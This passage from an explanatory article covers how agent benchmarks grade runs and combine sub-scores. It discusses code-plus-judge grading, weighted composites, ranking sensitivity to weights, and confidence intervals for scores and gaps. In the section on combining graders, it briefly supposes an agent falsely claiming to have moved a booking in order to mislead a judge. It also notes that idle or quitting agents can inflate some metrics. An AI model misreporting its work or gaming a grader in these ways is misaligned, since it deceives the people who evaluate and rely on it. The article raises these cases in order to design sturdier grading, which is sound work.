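Code-only grading therefore seems defensible for a benchmark that claims only to measure whether agents can find information and change records, but it is much harder to defend for one that claims to measure useful programming work.

### Combining code and a judge

The original WebArena grades most tasks with code and the rest with a judge. A benchmark can also use both on a single run. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version of τ²-bench, does this in the airline domain, according to its documentation. The agent must make the right tool calls, and a model decides whether it met goals stated in plain language. The retail, telecom and banking domains don't use a grading model. Earlier work on proactive agents graded τ²-bench's airline tasks only by strict state comparison, so two τ²-bench airline scores may not measure quite the same thing.

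Requiring a run to pass both a code check and a judge reduces false passes but increases false fails. If the code passes 95% of real successes, the judge passes 90%, and their errors are independent, only 85.5% of real successes pass both. It's best to run the code first. If an agent claims to have moved a booking but hasn't, the code check fails the run before the agent's message can mislead the judge. Skipping the judge on runs that have already failed also saves money.

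A judge can also help when code gives the final verdict, by flagging verdicts that may be wrong. Suppose an agent really succeeds on 300 of 1,000 runs, and the code and the judge have the error rates implied by the web study in the previous section. The code passes about 168 of the successes and 32 of the failures, so the reported success rate is 20%. If experts then review only the runs that the code failed and the judge passed, they read about 213 runs and find 110 missed successes. Correcting those verdicts raises the reported rate to 31%, close to the true 30%.

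This calculation assumes that the two graders make independent errors, which may be optimistic. The procedure would correct most of the error with experts reading about a fifth of the runs, but it would leave the code's 32 false passes in place, so the experts should also check a sample of the passes.

A model can also write tests for a program to run. When Zhu and colleagues re-examined KernelBench, they had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of the kernels and write a test for each one. People checked the tests, and a program then ran them on all the kernels, which revealed the 31-point overestimate mentioned earlier. The grading was repeatable because the model had finished its work before the grading began.

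Whatever the design, a leaderboard should report the two parts separately. If an agent leaves the right booking in 80% of runs but gets consent in only 60%, an average of 70% hides the low consent rate, which an airline needs to know about. TimeWarp keeps the judge's reference answers alongside its code checks, so researchers can score the same runs both ways and investigate where the results differ. It also reports a broken check as an error instead of giving the agent a zero.

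### How FrontierCode 2.0 grades a change

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tests whether a project's maintainer would merge an agent's change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, largely keeps the first version's grading methods, which Lu, Pan and colleagues describe in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026).

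| Question | Method | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change work? | Run hidden tests | Code |
| Does it work if the design differs from the reference? | An LLM adapts the tests or code, then the tests run | Both |
| Does it break the build or the style rules? | Run the project's own commands | Code |
| Are the agent's new tests meaningful? | Run them on the old code, where they must fail | Code |
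| Does it change only what it should? | Limit the files and lines, sometimes with an LLM check | Code or both |
| Is it readable and idiomatic? | An LLM reviews the change against written criteria | Judge |

The maintainer marks criteria as blockers if failing them would prevent a merge. A change that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the rubric it satisfies.

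In one task from the first version, the agent has to send every warning in a program through a new function. For long warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output was identical, so testing it couldn't reveal the problem. But if someone later changed where the function sends its text, the remaining lines would still go to the old place. A blocker required the whole message to go through the function, so Claude's solution scored 0.

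Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. More blockers lower scores even when each one is no harder. An agent with an independent 95% chance of clearing each blocker clears all of them 70% of the time if there are seven and 60% if there are ten. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and stricter grading could explain part of that drop.

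A correct patch could fail SWE-bench Verified's tests because it gave a function a different name. Having an LLM adapt the tests solves this problem, but the LLM may change a test so much that a wrong patch passes. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower false-pass rate than SWE-bench Pro's, but SWE-bench Pro may be easy to improve on, since OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

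The benchmark may also be stricter than real maintainers are about what to merge. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally accepted, and Cognition's reviews often found subtle faults in those original changes.

Outsiders can't easily check FrontierCode, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data. Epoch AI's page on the previous version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, has the label "Not enough info". Cognition also has a conflict of interest, because it sells a competing model, SWE-2, and advertises that model's FrontierCode result in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). SWE-2 came third of eight models on version 1.1 but sixth on version 2.0, with 23.9%. If Cognition had rigged the benchmark, SWE-2 would probably have done better, but an outside audit would be stronger evidence.

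### Cost, speed and judges that change

Unlike code, a judge costs money on every run, but the cost may still be modest for a leaderboard. At the rate of about \$100 per 1,000 runs mentioned earlier for Claude Opus 4.8, grading 20 models on 200 tasks, with five runs per task, would cost about \$2,000. Training an agent can take far more runs and needs quick verdicts, so the money and time saved by using code matter more there.

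Code is also easier to audit. ServiceNow's result files show the agent's original answer, the converted version and the expected value. They also include checksums, which change if anyone edits the grading code or the tasks. A judge's written reasoning is less useful for an audit because the verdict may change on a rerun.

Researchers have used different judges with WebArena's grading method. Zhou and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which applies the method to more tedious tasks, used GPT-4o, and *Surfer 2* (2025) used a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges on WebArena itself. The choice of judge matters little if the judge grades only the original 82 tasks, because changing its verdict on eight of them would move the overall score by one point.

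Replacing a judge shifts scores more when it grades every task. Suppose the old judge passes 90% of real successes and 20% of failures, and the new one passes 85% and 10%. An agent that really succeeds on 40% of tasks would drop from 48% to 40% without having changed. To measure such a shift, maintainers should keep complete records of the benchmark's runs and have both judges grade the same ones, with expert labels for a sample, before the old model becomes unavailable. With an open-weight judge, they can keep a copy and avoid that deadline, but the strongest judge available may not be open.

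Grading with code doesn't guarantee comparable scores either. The "Hard" subset of WebArena-Verified has 137 tasks in the original paper and 258 in the release that ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026) describes. Two results on "WebArena-Verified Hard" may therefore come from different sets of tasks, even though both use a deterministic grader.

### Choosing a grader

| What the benchmark grades | Grader | Main precaution |
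|---|---|---|
| A date, amount, name or other typed answer | Code | State the format in the task and accept equivalent forms |
| A database or file with a known set of correct end states | Code | Look for unwanted changes and test an agent that does nothing |
| Writing, layout or another open-ended result | Judge | Compare it with experts on difficult cases, not just easy ones |
| Conduct that only the messages show | Judge | Give it the full record |
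| A definite result that also has to be good work | Code first, then a judge | Report the two parts separately |
| A definite result, but the code fails many good runs | Code, with a judge to flag verdicts for human review | Check a sample of the passes too |
| Progress over several years | Code where possible | Record the version of the grader and tasks, and regrade old runs after any change |

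## How do leaderboards combine sub-scores into one number?

Version 4 of BFCL has 22 sets of tasks, and 21 of them count towards a single overall score. EvalScope gives this formula:

$$\text{overall} = 0.4A + 0.3M + 0.1L + 0.1N + 0.1H$$

*A* is the agentic score, for web search and memory tasks, and *M* is the score for multi-turn conversations. *L* ("live") covers single-turn requests that use functions contributed by users, and *N* ("non-live") covers those that experts put together for the benchmark. *H* ("hallucination") covers requests where the model should not call any function. The weights reflect a judgement about which abilities matter most, and a developer who only needs single calls could reasonably choose different ones.

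### Averages within averages

Each of the five category scores is itself an average. EvalScope's documentation includes results for Qwen-Plus, an Alibaba model, on ten tasks from each set.

| Category | Scores of its sets | Category score | Weight | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | Search 70, 40; memory 10, 30, 10 | 35.8 | 40% | 14.3 |
| Multi-turn | 50, 10, 20, 70 | 37.5 | 30% | 11.3 |
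| Live | 100, 80, 90, 70 | 85.0 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Non-live | Simple calls 100, 50, 60; others 90, 90, 90 | 85.0 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Hallucination | 100, 90 | 95.0 | 10% | 9.5 |
| **Overall** | | | | **52.1** |

BFCL's software calculates the agentic score of 35.8 by averaging the two search sets (55) and the three memory sets (16.7) separately, then averaging those two results. A plain average of the five sets would be 32. In the non-live category, the software similarly averages the simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript before combining the result with the other three sets. For the live category, this run doesn't show whether larger sets count for more in the full benchmark, because every set had ten tasks.

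This nesting gives individual tasks very different weights. Search and memory each make up 20% of the overall score, but there are 200 search questions and 465 memory questions, so one search question is worth 0.10 points and one memory question 0.04. The simple Python calls are worth 0.8 points combined, while each of the two sets of search questions is worth 10.

A fault in a heavily weighted category can lower the overall score a lot. EvalScope warns that the search tasks may all score zero if the user hasn't set up access to the search service. In the run above, that would cut the overall score from 52.1 to 41.1 without any change in the model.

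### Two models 0.3 points apart

Here are two invented models under the same formula.

| Category | Weight | Model A | Model B | B's lead | Weighted lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 40% | 60 | 66 | +6 | +2.4 |
| Multi-turn | 30% | 70 | 60 | −10 | −3.0 |
| Live | 10% | 80 | 84 | +4 | +0.4 |
| Non-live | 10% | 90 | 92 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Hallucination | 10% | 85 | 88 | +3 | +0.3 |
| **Overall** | | **70.5** | **70.8** | | **+0.3** |

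B is ahead. But if multi-turn tasks counted for 40% and agentic tasks for 30%, A would lead by 71.5 to 70.2.

A smaller swap would also change the winner. Moving one percentage point of weight from agentic to multi-turn tasks shrinks B's lead by 0.16 points, because B loses 0.06 of its advantage on agentic tasks and A gains 0.10 on multi-turn tasks. A shift of about two percentage points erases the lead. With the three smaller categories left at 10% each, B wins only if agentic tasks get more than 38.1% of the weight, and it is hard to think of a reason to choose 40% over 38%.

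The overall scores also hide the most useful information for a user, which is that A is much better at long conversations and B is somewhat better at everything else. Based on those differences alone, someone building a customer service agent should probably pick A, and someone building a research assistant should probably pick B.

### The same answers under another formula

A new version of a benchmark can change every model's score even if the models' answers stay the same. Suppose an earlier version had no agentic or hallucination categories and averaged the other three. A would have scored 80.0 and B 78.7. Under the current formula they score 70.5 and 70.8, so both seem to have got worse, and B has overtaken A.

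Version 4 of BFCL added search and memory tasks, so its overall scores can't be compared with those from version 3. The sub-scores may be comparable if the tasks and the grader haven't changed, and a reader who has them can apply one formula to both sets of results. EvalScope's instructions tell users to install a dated release of BFCL's software. A published score should include that date along with the version number.

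### Stated weight and effective weight

A sub-score affects the ranking only if models differ on it. Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*, had seven models run a simulated online clothes shop for 30 to 45 days. Business growth makes up 70% of the score. Reliability, meaning prompt shipping and proper handling of returns, makes up 20%. The last 10% is for continuity, the share of the shop's time windows that the agent attended. This is how the three parts account for the gap between the first and the last model:

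| Part | Stated weight | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Muse Spark 1.2 | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 70% | 0.614 | 0.226 | 87% |
| Reliability | 20% | 0.852 | 0.644 | 13% |
| Continuity | 10% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |

All seven models got full marks for continuity, so that part added 0.1 to every score and had no effect on the ranking. Before Raghuvanshi and colleagues tightened the rule, an agent could quit after 5 of 60 windows and still get full marks. Under the current rule, a smaller model in their training experiment averaged only 0.521, so continuity would matter on a leaderboard that included such models.

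The effective weight of a sub-score is roughly its stated weight multiplied by how much the models differ on it. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 800 financial questions that require calls to data tools, and averaged nine metrics with equal weights of about 11% each. Scores for choosing the right tools range from 0.109 to 0.896, while scores for avoiding repeated identical calls range only from 0.906 to 1.000. The tool-choice metric can therefore separate two models' averages by about eight times as much as the repeated-call metric.

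The metric for repeated calls also rewards doing very little. Qwen-3.5-9B, the last-placed model, has a perfect score on it and on step efficiency, which compares the number of turns with a reference. Cao and colleagues explain that weak models look efficient because they make few calls or stop early. These two perfect scores contribute 0.222 of Qwen's overall 0.412, so more than half of its score comes from metrics that an idle agent might also do well on.

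A leaderboard can also unintentionally count an ability twice, when two sub-scores measure nearly the same thing. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compared how 109 models ranked on 20 BFCL categories and found that the categories formed only seven groups. One group contained the simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, with correlations of up to 0.84. BFCL sensibly averages the three languages first, which keeps one skill from counting three times.

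### When a good score offsets a failure

In a weighted average, points are interchangeable. A model can make up for a serious failure by collecting enough small successes elsewhere.

Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), in *BankerToolBench*, asked agents to do the work of junior investment bankers, such as building a financial model in Excel. Each task has a rubric with about 150 criteria on average. A criterion has a weight of 1 if it is nice to have, 3 if minor, 5 if major and 10 if critical, and the score for a task is the weighted share of criteria that the agent's files satisfy:

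$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of a criterion and $p_i$ is 1 if the files pass it and 0 if they don't. With 150 criteria and an average weight of 4, the weights add up to 600. Failing one critical criterion would lower the score by only 1.7 points out of 100, even though a banker couldn't send the file to a client.

The two measures can be far apart, as the published results show. The best model, GPT-5.4, satisfied a little over half of the criteria, but only 2% of its deliverables passed every critical criterion. Bankers who separately rated the agents' work didn't consider any of it ready to send as it was. Lau and colleagues therefore recommend using the score to compare models, and report a separate pass rate to show how much of the work is usable.

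Another solution is to make some criteria mandatory, as FrontierCode does with its blockers. This suits indispensable requirements, but if a benchmark makes too many criteria mandatory, nearly every run scores zero and the ranking depends on a handful of tasks.

### A 10% weight that counted for almost nothing

A competition in late 2025 shows what happens when sub-scores are on different scales. Teams built agents to answer maintenance questions about industrial equipment, with one track for planning and one for execution. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, give the formula for each track:

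$$C = 0.6\,S_{\text{public}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{hidden}} + 0.1\,\tau$$

The first two terms are a team's scores on public and hidden scenarios, and $\tau$ is a semantic-match score. The final score was 40% planning and 60% execution.

The semantic match score, $\tau$, has a nominal weight of 10%, but it ran from 0 to 1 while the public and hidden scores ran from 0 to 100, and nobody converted it to the same scale. It could therefore add at most 0.1 points, compared with up to 90 from the other two scores combined. In practice, it never added more than 0.05.

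| Formula | First | Second | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | Smart Maintenance Crew | WaterLevel | 0.227 |
| Without the semantic match | Smart Maintenance Crew | WaterLevel | 0.230 |
| Semantic match rescaled to 0–100 | WaterLevel | Smart Maintenance Crew | 0.126 |
| Planning and execution weighted equally | WaterLevel | Smart Maintenance Crew | 0.398 |

Removing the term barely changes the result. Giving it the weight stated in the formula changes the winner and swaps third and fourth place. The published ranking doesn't seem to have followed the organisers' own rule as most readers would understand it.

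The track weights mattered just as much. Smart Maintenance Crew did better at execution, and WaterLevel did better at planning. Based on the published track scores, Smart Maintenance Crew wins only if execution gets more than about 56% of the weight, and execution got 60%.

Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of track weight and semantic-match scale, and the official winner came first in 44% of them. The other 56% is not the probability that the wrong team won, because the weights they tried range from ignoring execution to ignoring planning, and few organisers would choose either extreme. The small changes in the table are stronger evidence that the result was fragile.

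Each track also had only 11 public scenarios, so a single public execution scenario was worth about 3.3 points of the final score, or 14 times the winning margin. The formula gave public scenarios twice the weight of hidden ones, although public execution scores did not correlate significantly with hidden ones ($-0.13$, across 13 entries). Teams could keep adjusting their agents to the public scores, so the hidden scenarios were probably the better test of how an agent would do on new questions.

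### Combining code and a judge in one score

Programs and LLM judges often produce scores on different scales, so a composite that uses both can easily have the same problem. The composite also has to give each kind of grader a weight.

In FinTrace, code calculates three of the nine metrics: tool choice, step efficiency and repeated calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the other six, which include the logic of the steps and the correctness of the final answer. The overall score is a plain average, so the six judged metrics carry 67% of the weight.

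Cao and colleagues tested giving code and the judge half the weight each. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, neighbours in the middle of the table, changed places. However, based on the published averages, Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead over GPT-5.4 for second place shrank from 0.013 under the original formula to 0.002 under the rebalanced one. If code had about 54% of the weight, GPT-5.4 would be second.

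Replacing the judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro did change second place, which GPT-5.4 took with 0.734 to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.731. Cao and colleagues found no sign that the new judge favoured its own family, since DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed near the bottom, falling from ninth place to tenth. The original judge may still have favoured Claude models, including itself. That would explain the change in second place, but so small a change could easily have another cause.

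The new judge also changed the scores. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.788 to 0.767 and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.508 to 0.544, although the code metrics did not change.

A smaller issue is how the judge's ratings are scaled. The judge rates runs from 1 to 5, and the published scores divide these ratings by five, so the worst possible rating becomes 0.2 instead of 0. Converting 1 to 0 and 5 to 1 would lower Qwen-3.5-9B's overall score from 0.412 to 0.290 and give the judge's metrics somewhat more influence. It would not change the order of the 13 models.

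### Other ways to combine scores

**Rescaling before averaging** gives each sub-score a similar spread. Suppose the scores in one category range from 20 to 80 and those in another from 94 to 98. Agent X scores 60 and 95, and agent Y scores 55 and 98. X has the higher plain average, 77.5 to 76.5. If the benchmark rescales each category so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 100, X averages 46 and Y averages 79.

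Y now wins because of three points in a category where everyone does well, and those three points might be luck. The result also depends on which other agents are on the leaderboard. If a weak agent joins with a score of 50 in the second category, X's 95 becomes 94 after rescaling. X then leads again, 80 to 79, even though neither X nor Y has changed.

Fixed reference points prevent this. Raghuvanshi and colleagues ran simple scripted policies in their shop and used the results to set the scale for business growth. Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CogArena*, compared agents with people. Their agents take part in psychology experiments through a web browser, and each accuracy metric is converted with

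$$\Phi\left(\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $x$ is the agent's result, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for people, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An agent that matches the average person gets 0.50. One standard deviation above the average gives 0.84, and two give 0.98, so further improvement adds less and less.

CogArena's composite score gives completion a weight of 15%, accuracy 35% and similarity to human behaviour 50%. Two of its ten tasks have no accuracy score because they measure preferences or attitudes to risk, where there isn't always a better answer. For these, Fernandez and colleagues divide the missing 35% between the other two scores in proportion to their weights, which makes completion 23% and similarity 77%. But a task that an agent abandons without producing any scores counts as zero, because leaving it out would let an agent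 raise its average by giving up on tasks it does badly.

**The geometric mean** multiplies scores instead of adding them, which penalises uneven results. An agent with 90 and 40 in two equally weighted categories has an ordinary average of 65, ahead of an agent with 64 in both. The first agent's geometric mean is only $\sqrt{90 \times 40} = 60$, so it comes second. This ranking makes sense when a user needs both abilities. However, a single zero makes the whole score zero, even if a broken search connection caused it. In the BFCL example, the weighted geometric mean leaves B just ahead, at 69.9 to 69.7.

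**Average rank and win rate** ignore the size of the gaps. Model B beats model A in four of the five BFCL categories, so its win rate is 80%. Its only loss, by ten points in multi-turn tasks, counts the same as its two-point win in the non-live category. However, scales no longer matter, so the mistake in the maintenance competition couldn't have happened. Lau and colleagues calculate win rates over tasks. GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.2 on 70% of the banking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 54%. These figures show how consistent a lead is better than two averages do.

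**The median** is the middle value of the sub-scores. Claude Opus 4.6 has a median of 0.828 and a mean of 0.788 over FinTrace's nine metrics. Cao and colleagues point out that if its score for correct answers fell from 0.530 to zero, the mean would drop to 0.729 but the median wouldn't change. They present this as robustness, but for someone choosing a financial assistant it looks more like a defect, because an agent could stop giving any correct answers and keep the same median.

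**A statistical model of ability and difficulty** can compare agents that haven't taken the same tests. In the simplest version, an agent with ability $\theta$ completes a task of difficulty $b$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Suppose agent X has taken only an easy benchmark and agent Y only a hard one, and both scored 50%. A third agent has taken both, scoring 73% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. The third agent's results imply that the hard benchmark is one unit harder on the model's scale. The model therefore places Y one unit above X, whereas a plain average would rank them equally, and it predicts that Y would score about 73% on the easy benchmark.

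This is useful when new benchmarks keep appearing and few agents have taken all of them. But the simple model assumes that one kind of ability explains every result, so it would give models A and B nearly equal abilities and hide that one is good at conversations and the other at research. It is also harder for readers to check than a weighted average.

All of these methods still require judgement. A plain average is easy to understand and recompute, so it's a reasonable default for most agent benchmarks, as long as the sub-scores share a scale and appear next to the total.

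### How often do the weights decide the winner?

Sha and Zhao tested this on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which averaged six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following. The leaderboard ranked language models, not agents, but it is a good example of a multi-benchmark index because it covered 4,576 models. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights and checked which model ranked first with each set.

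| How far the weights strayed from equal | Winner changed |
|---|---|
| Slightly | 12% |
| Moderately | 19% |
| Any combination equally likely | 38% |
| Mostly one or two benchmarks | 63% |

In the 38% case, 23 models came first at least once. That setting includes weights that hardly anyone would defend, such as 70% for a single benchmark, so 12–19% is a better guide to reasonable disagreement about weights. The original winner ranked 441st in mathematics.

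Dropping a benchmark had a similar effect. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. When Sha and Zhao left out MMLU-Pro, the leader fell to fourth place, even though the overall order of the thousands of models barely changed. The rank correlation between the old and new orders (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.946, which means that fewer than 3% of all pairs of models switched order.

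StoreBench's ranking was much more stable. Raghuvanshi and colleagues recalculated it with a 40% weight on reliability, then with business growth alone. The top four models and the last one kept their places both times. The only change was that GPT-5.6 Sol overtook Gemini 3.8 Flash when reliability counted for more.

They tested only two alternatives, but their sub-scores show that the result is more general:

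| Model | Business | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 |

Each model beats the one below it on both measures, and all four have the same continuity score, so no set of positive weights can change their order.

The comparison with people is less secure. Human experts scored 0.708 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.700. The humans earned slightly less (0.599) but scored higher overall because they were more reliable (0.944). With continuity's weight fixed at 10%, the model would lead if the weight on business growth were above about 77% instead of 70%. The human score also includes some replacement attempts, and counting only the earliest completed attempt at each task lowers it to 0.656, below the model's score.

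Cao and colleagues ran the widest set of robustness checks among the agent benchmarks. Besides changing the weights of the code checks and the LLM judge, they removed each of the nine metrics in turn and replaced the mean with the median. The same three models stayed on top in every check. The lowest rank correlation was 0.974, which with 13 models means that one of the 78 pairs swapped order.

The model that led in every test can still be the wrong choice for a reader who cares mainly about correct final answers. GPT-5.4 scored highest on those, with 3.00 out of 5 against 2.65 for Claude Opus 4.6, but it came third overall. None of the tests gave most of the weight to correct answers.

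Lau and colleagues ran every agent three times and got the same ranking each time. This shows that chance variation between runs didn't affect the order, but it doesn't test whether different weights would. Their results by category suggest that the weights could matter, because GPT-5.4 leads on following instructions, internal consistency and transparency, while Claude Opus 4.6 leads on client readiness and on risk and compliance.

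### What makes a ranking stable

The lead of one model over another is the sum of its leads on each sub-score, multiplied by the weights:

$$D = \sum_i w_i d_i$$

If every $d_i$ is positive, the leader stays ahead under any positive weights, as with the top four in StoreBench. If some are negative, changing the weights can erase the lead, and the size of the lead affects how large a change that takes. Model B's 0.3-point lead disappeared when the weights shifted by two percentage points. A 3-point lead with the same pattern of strengths would have survived a shift of about 19 percentage points.

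Correlated sub-scores make it more likely that a model ahead on one is ahead on all. When two sub-scores have the same spread and a correlation of $\rho$, the correlation of their average with each of them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \rho}{2}}$$

For BBH and MMLU-Pro, this gives 0.99, so weighting one more than the other makes almost no difference. But in a selected group of 188 models, scores on a mathematics benchmark and a multi-step reasoning benchmark had a correlation of $-0.64$. Their average has a correlation of only 0.42 with each, and any other weighting would lower the correlation with one of them. Across all 4,576 models, the correlation between the same two benchmarks was about $+0.5$, mostly because large models score higher than small ones on both.

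How stable a ranking looks depends on which models it includes. Weights rarely matter when a leaderboard compares strong models with weak ones, since the strong models win almost everywhere. They matter more among close rivals with different strengths, which are the models most readers are choosing between. The number of close rivals matters too. The Open LLM Leaderboard had thousands of models, including many near the top that could overtake the leader, whereas StoreBench had only seven models.

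A maintainer can check how much a ranking depends on the weights using only the table of sub-scores. For each pair of neighbours, one line of arithmetic shows how far the weights would have to move before the order changed. A leaderboard could print the result next to the score, such as "B leads A if agentic tasks count for more than 38%." Even a lead that no sensible weights would reverse may be too small to distinguish from chance, depending on the standard error of the composite.

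## How large must a gap be before it means anything?

A benchmark can include only a few of the requests that an airline's customers might make. If its authors had written 50 other tasks of the same kind, every agent would have scored a little higher or lower. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar tasks would give. For a success rate $p$, with one attempt at each of $n$ independent tasks, it is

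$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score should contain the true success rate about 95% of the time. These are the values for an agent that succeeds half the time:

| Tasks | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | ±13.9 points |
| 300 | 2.9 points | ±5.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ±3.1 points |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. The standard error is smaller for very high or very low scores. For example, at 90% success, it is 1.7 points with 300 tasks.

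*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a larger, unseen pool. This is an idealisation, because benchmark authors don't pick tasks at random, but it suits most readers, who want to know how an agent would do on similar tasks. The formula accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks and in the attempts, so adding tasks won't correct for a grader that systematically passes failed runs.

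### Small task sets and repeated templates

The usual confidence interval assumes that a score's errors follow a bell curve, which is roughly true with several hundred tasks but not with 20. If an agent passes all 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the score were certain. If it passes 19, the interval runs from 85% to 105%, past the maximum possible score. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found both problems in the results of a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. In the paper's simulations, even with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

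They recommend the Wilson interval, among others. It contains every true success rate that would make the observed score $\hat p$ unsurprising:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95%. For 19 passes out of 20 it runs from 76% to 99%, and for 20 out of 20 from 84% to 100%. A simple Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely works about as well.

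Tasks built from one template cause a different problem. Suppose a benchmark has 100 rebooking tasks, made from ten templates by changing the names, dates and flights. An agent that misunderstands one template will probably fail all ten tasks made from it, so the benchmark contains much less information than 100 separate tasks would.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on grade-school mathematics problems. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw of problems to another. With 100 problems from ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The ordinary interval stayed about as wide, so it contained the true score only 51% of the time. The variance grows by a factor called the design effect,

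$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same template. Qiu's estimate of $\rho$ was 0.74, so ten problems per template give a design effect of 7.7. The 100 problems were worth about 13 independent ones.

A shared source can matter less than this. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between tasks from the same code repository was only about 0.03. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

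Clustered standard errors treat each template or repository as a unit, which corrects for correlation between its tasks when there are enough units. In one of Miller's examples, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. But Qiu found that with only ten templates, resampling whole templates gave intervals that contained the true score just 85% of the time. Estimating the correlation, $\rho$, from earlier results on similar tasks worked better. *WebArena Verified* reports template-level averages with 95% intervals, which stops a template with many tasks from dominating the score.

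### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 500 tasks once.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 276 | 36 |
| **A fails** | 24 | 164 |

A scores 62.4% and B 60.0%. The 440 tasks on which they agree don't favour either model, so the 2.4-point gap comes entirely from the other 60. If A alone passes $b$ tasks and B alone passes $c$, the standard error of the gap is

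$$SE_{A-B} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b = 36$ and $c = 24$, the standard error of A's lead is 1.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.6 to +5.4 points. A is more likely than B to be the better model, but the evidence isn't clear. If the models were equally good and each of the 60 tasks on which they differ were a coin toss, one side would win by 36 to 24 or more about 15% of the time. A split of 39 to 21 or wider would occur less than 3% of the time, so it would be much more convincing.

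This calculation is a paired comparison. Treating the two scores as results from separate tests would give an error twice as large, $\sqrt{2.17^2 + 2.19^2}$, or 3.1 points. Pairing reduces the error because the same tasks tend to be hard for both models. If the benchmark happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall and the gap between them changes little.

A paired comparison needs the result of each task, which many leaderboards don't publish. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, with one attempt per task, the paired standard error of the gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's own score. For models near 60% on 500 tasks, that is 2.2 points, so a gap should be at least 4.3 points before a reader trusts it. The error in the example is smaller because A and B disagree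 on only 60 tasks, while the rule implies about 120 for a typical pair.

Separate error bars can hide a difference between models that a paired comparison would show. If two versions of a model differ on only ten tasks and the newer one does better on all ten, that is good evidence of an improvement, even if their intervals are wide and overlap. Wang therefore recommends comparing every pair of models directly.

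### The error of a composite score

A composite score is a weighted sum of sub-scores, so if the sub-scores are off by $e_1, e_2, \ldots$, the composite is off by $\sum_i w_i e_i$. When each category has its own tasks, these errors are independent, and a high score in one category partly cancels a low one in another. The variances add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

$$SE_C = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\, SE_i^2}$$

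In the previous section, model B led model A by 70.8 to 70.5 under BFCL's weights. The table uses the two models' sub-scores and illustrative task counts.

| Category | Weight | Tasks | A's standard error | Weighted, A | Weighted, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 40% | 665 | 1.90 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Multi-turn | 30% | 800 | 1.62 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Live | 10% | 1,000 | 1.26 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Non-live | 10% | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
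| Hallucination | 10% | 1,000 | 1.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| **Composite** | | **4,465** | | **0.92** | **0.92** |

Each composite has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the gap would be 1.3 points. Pairing the results by task might reduce it to about 0.9, if Wang's rule also holds for composites. Either way, a lead of 0.3 points doesn't show which model is better, even if the weights are right. Detecting a lead this small would take about 35 times as many tasks.

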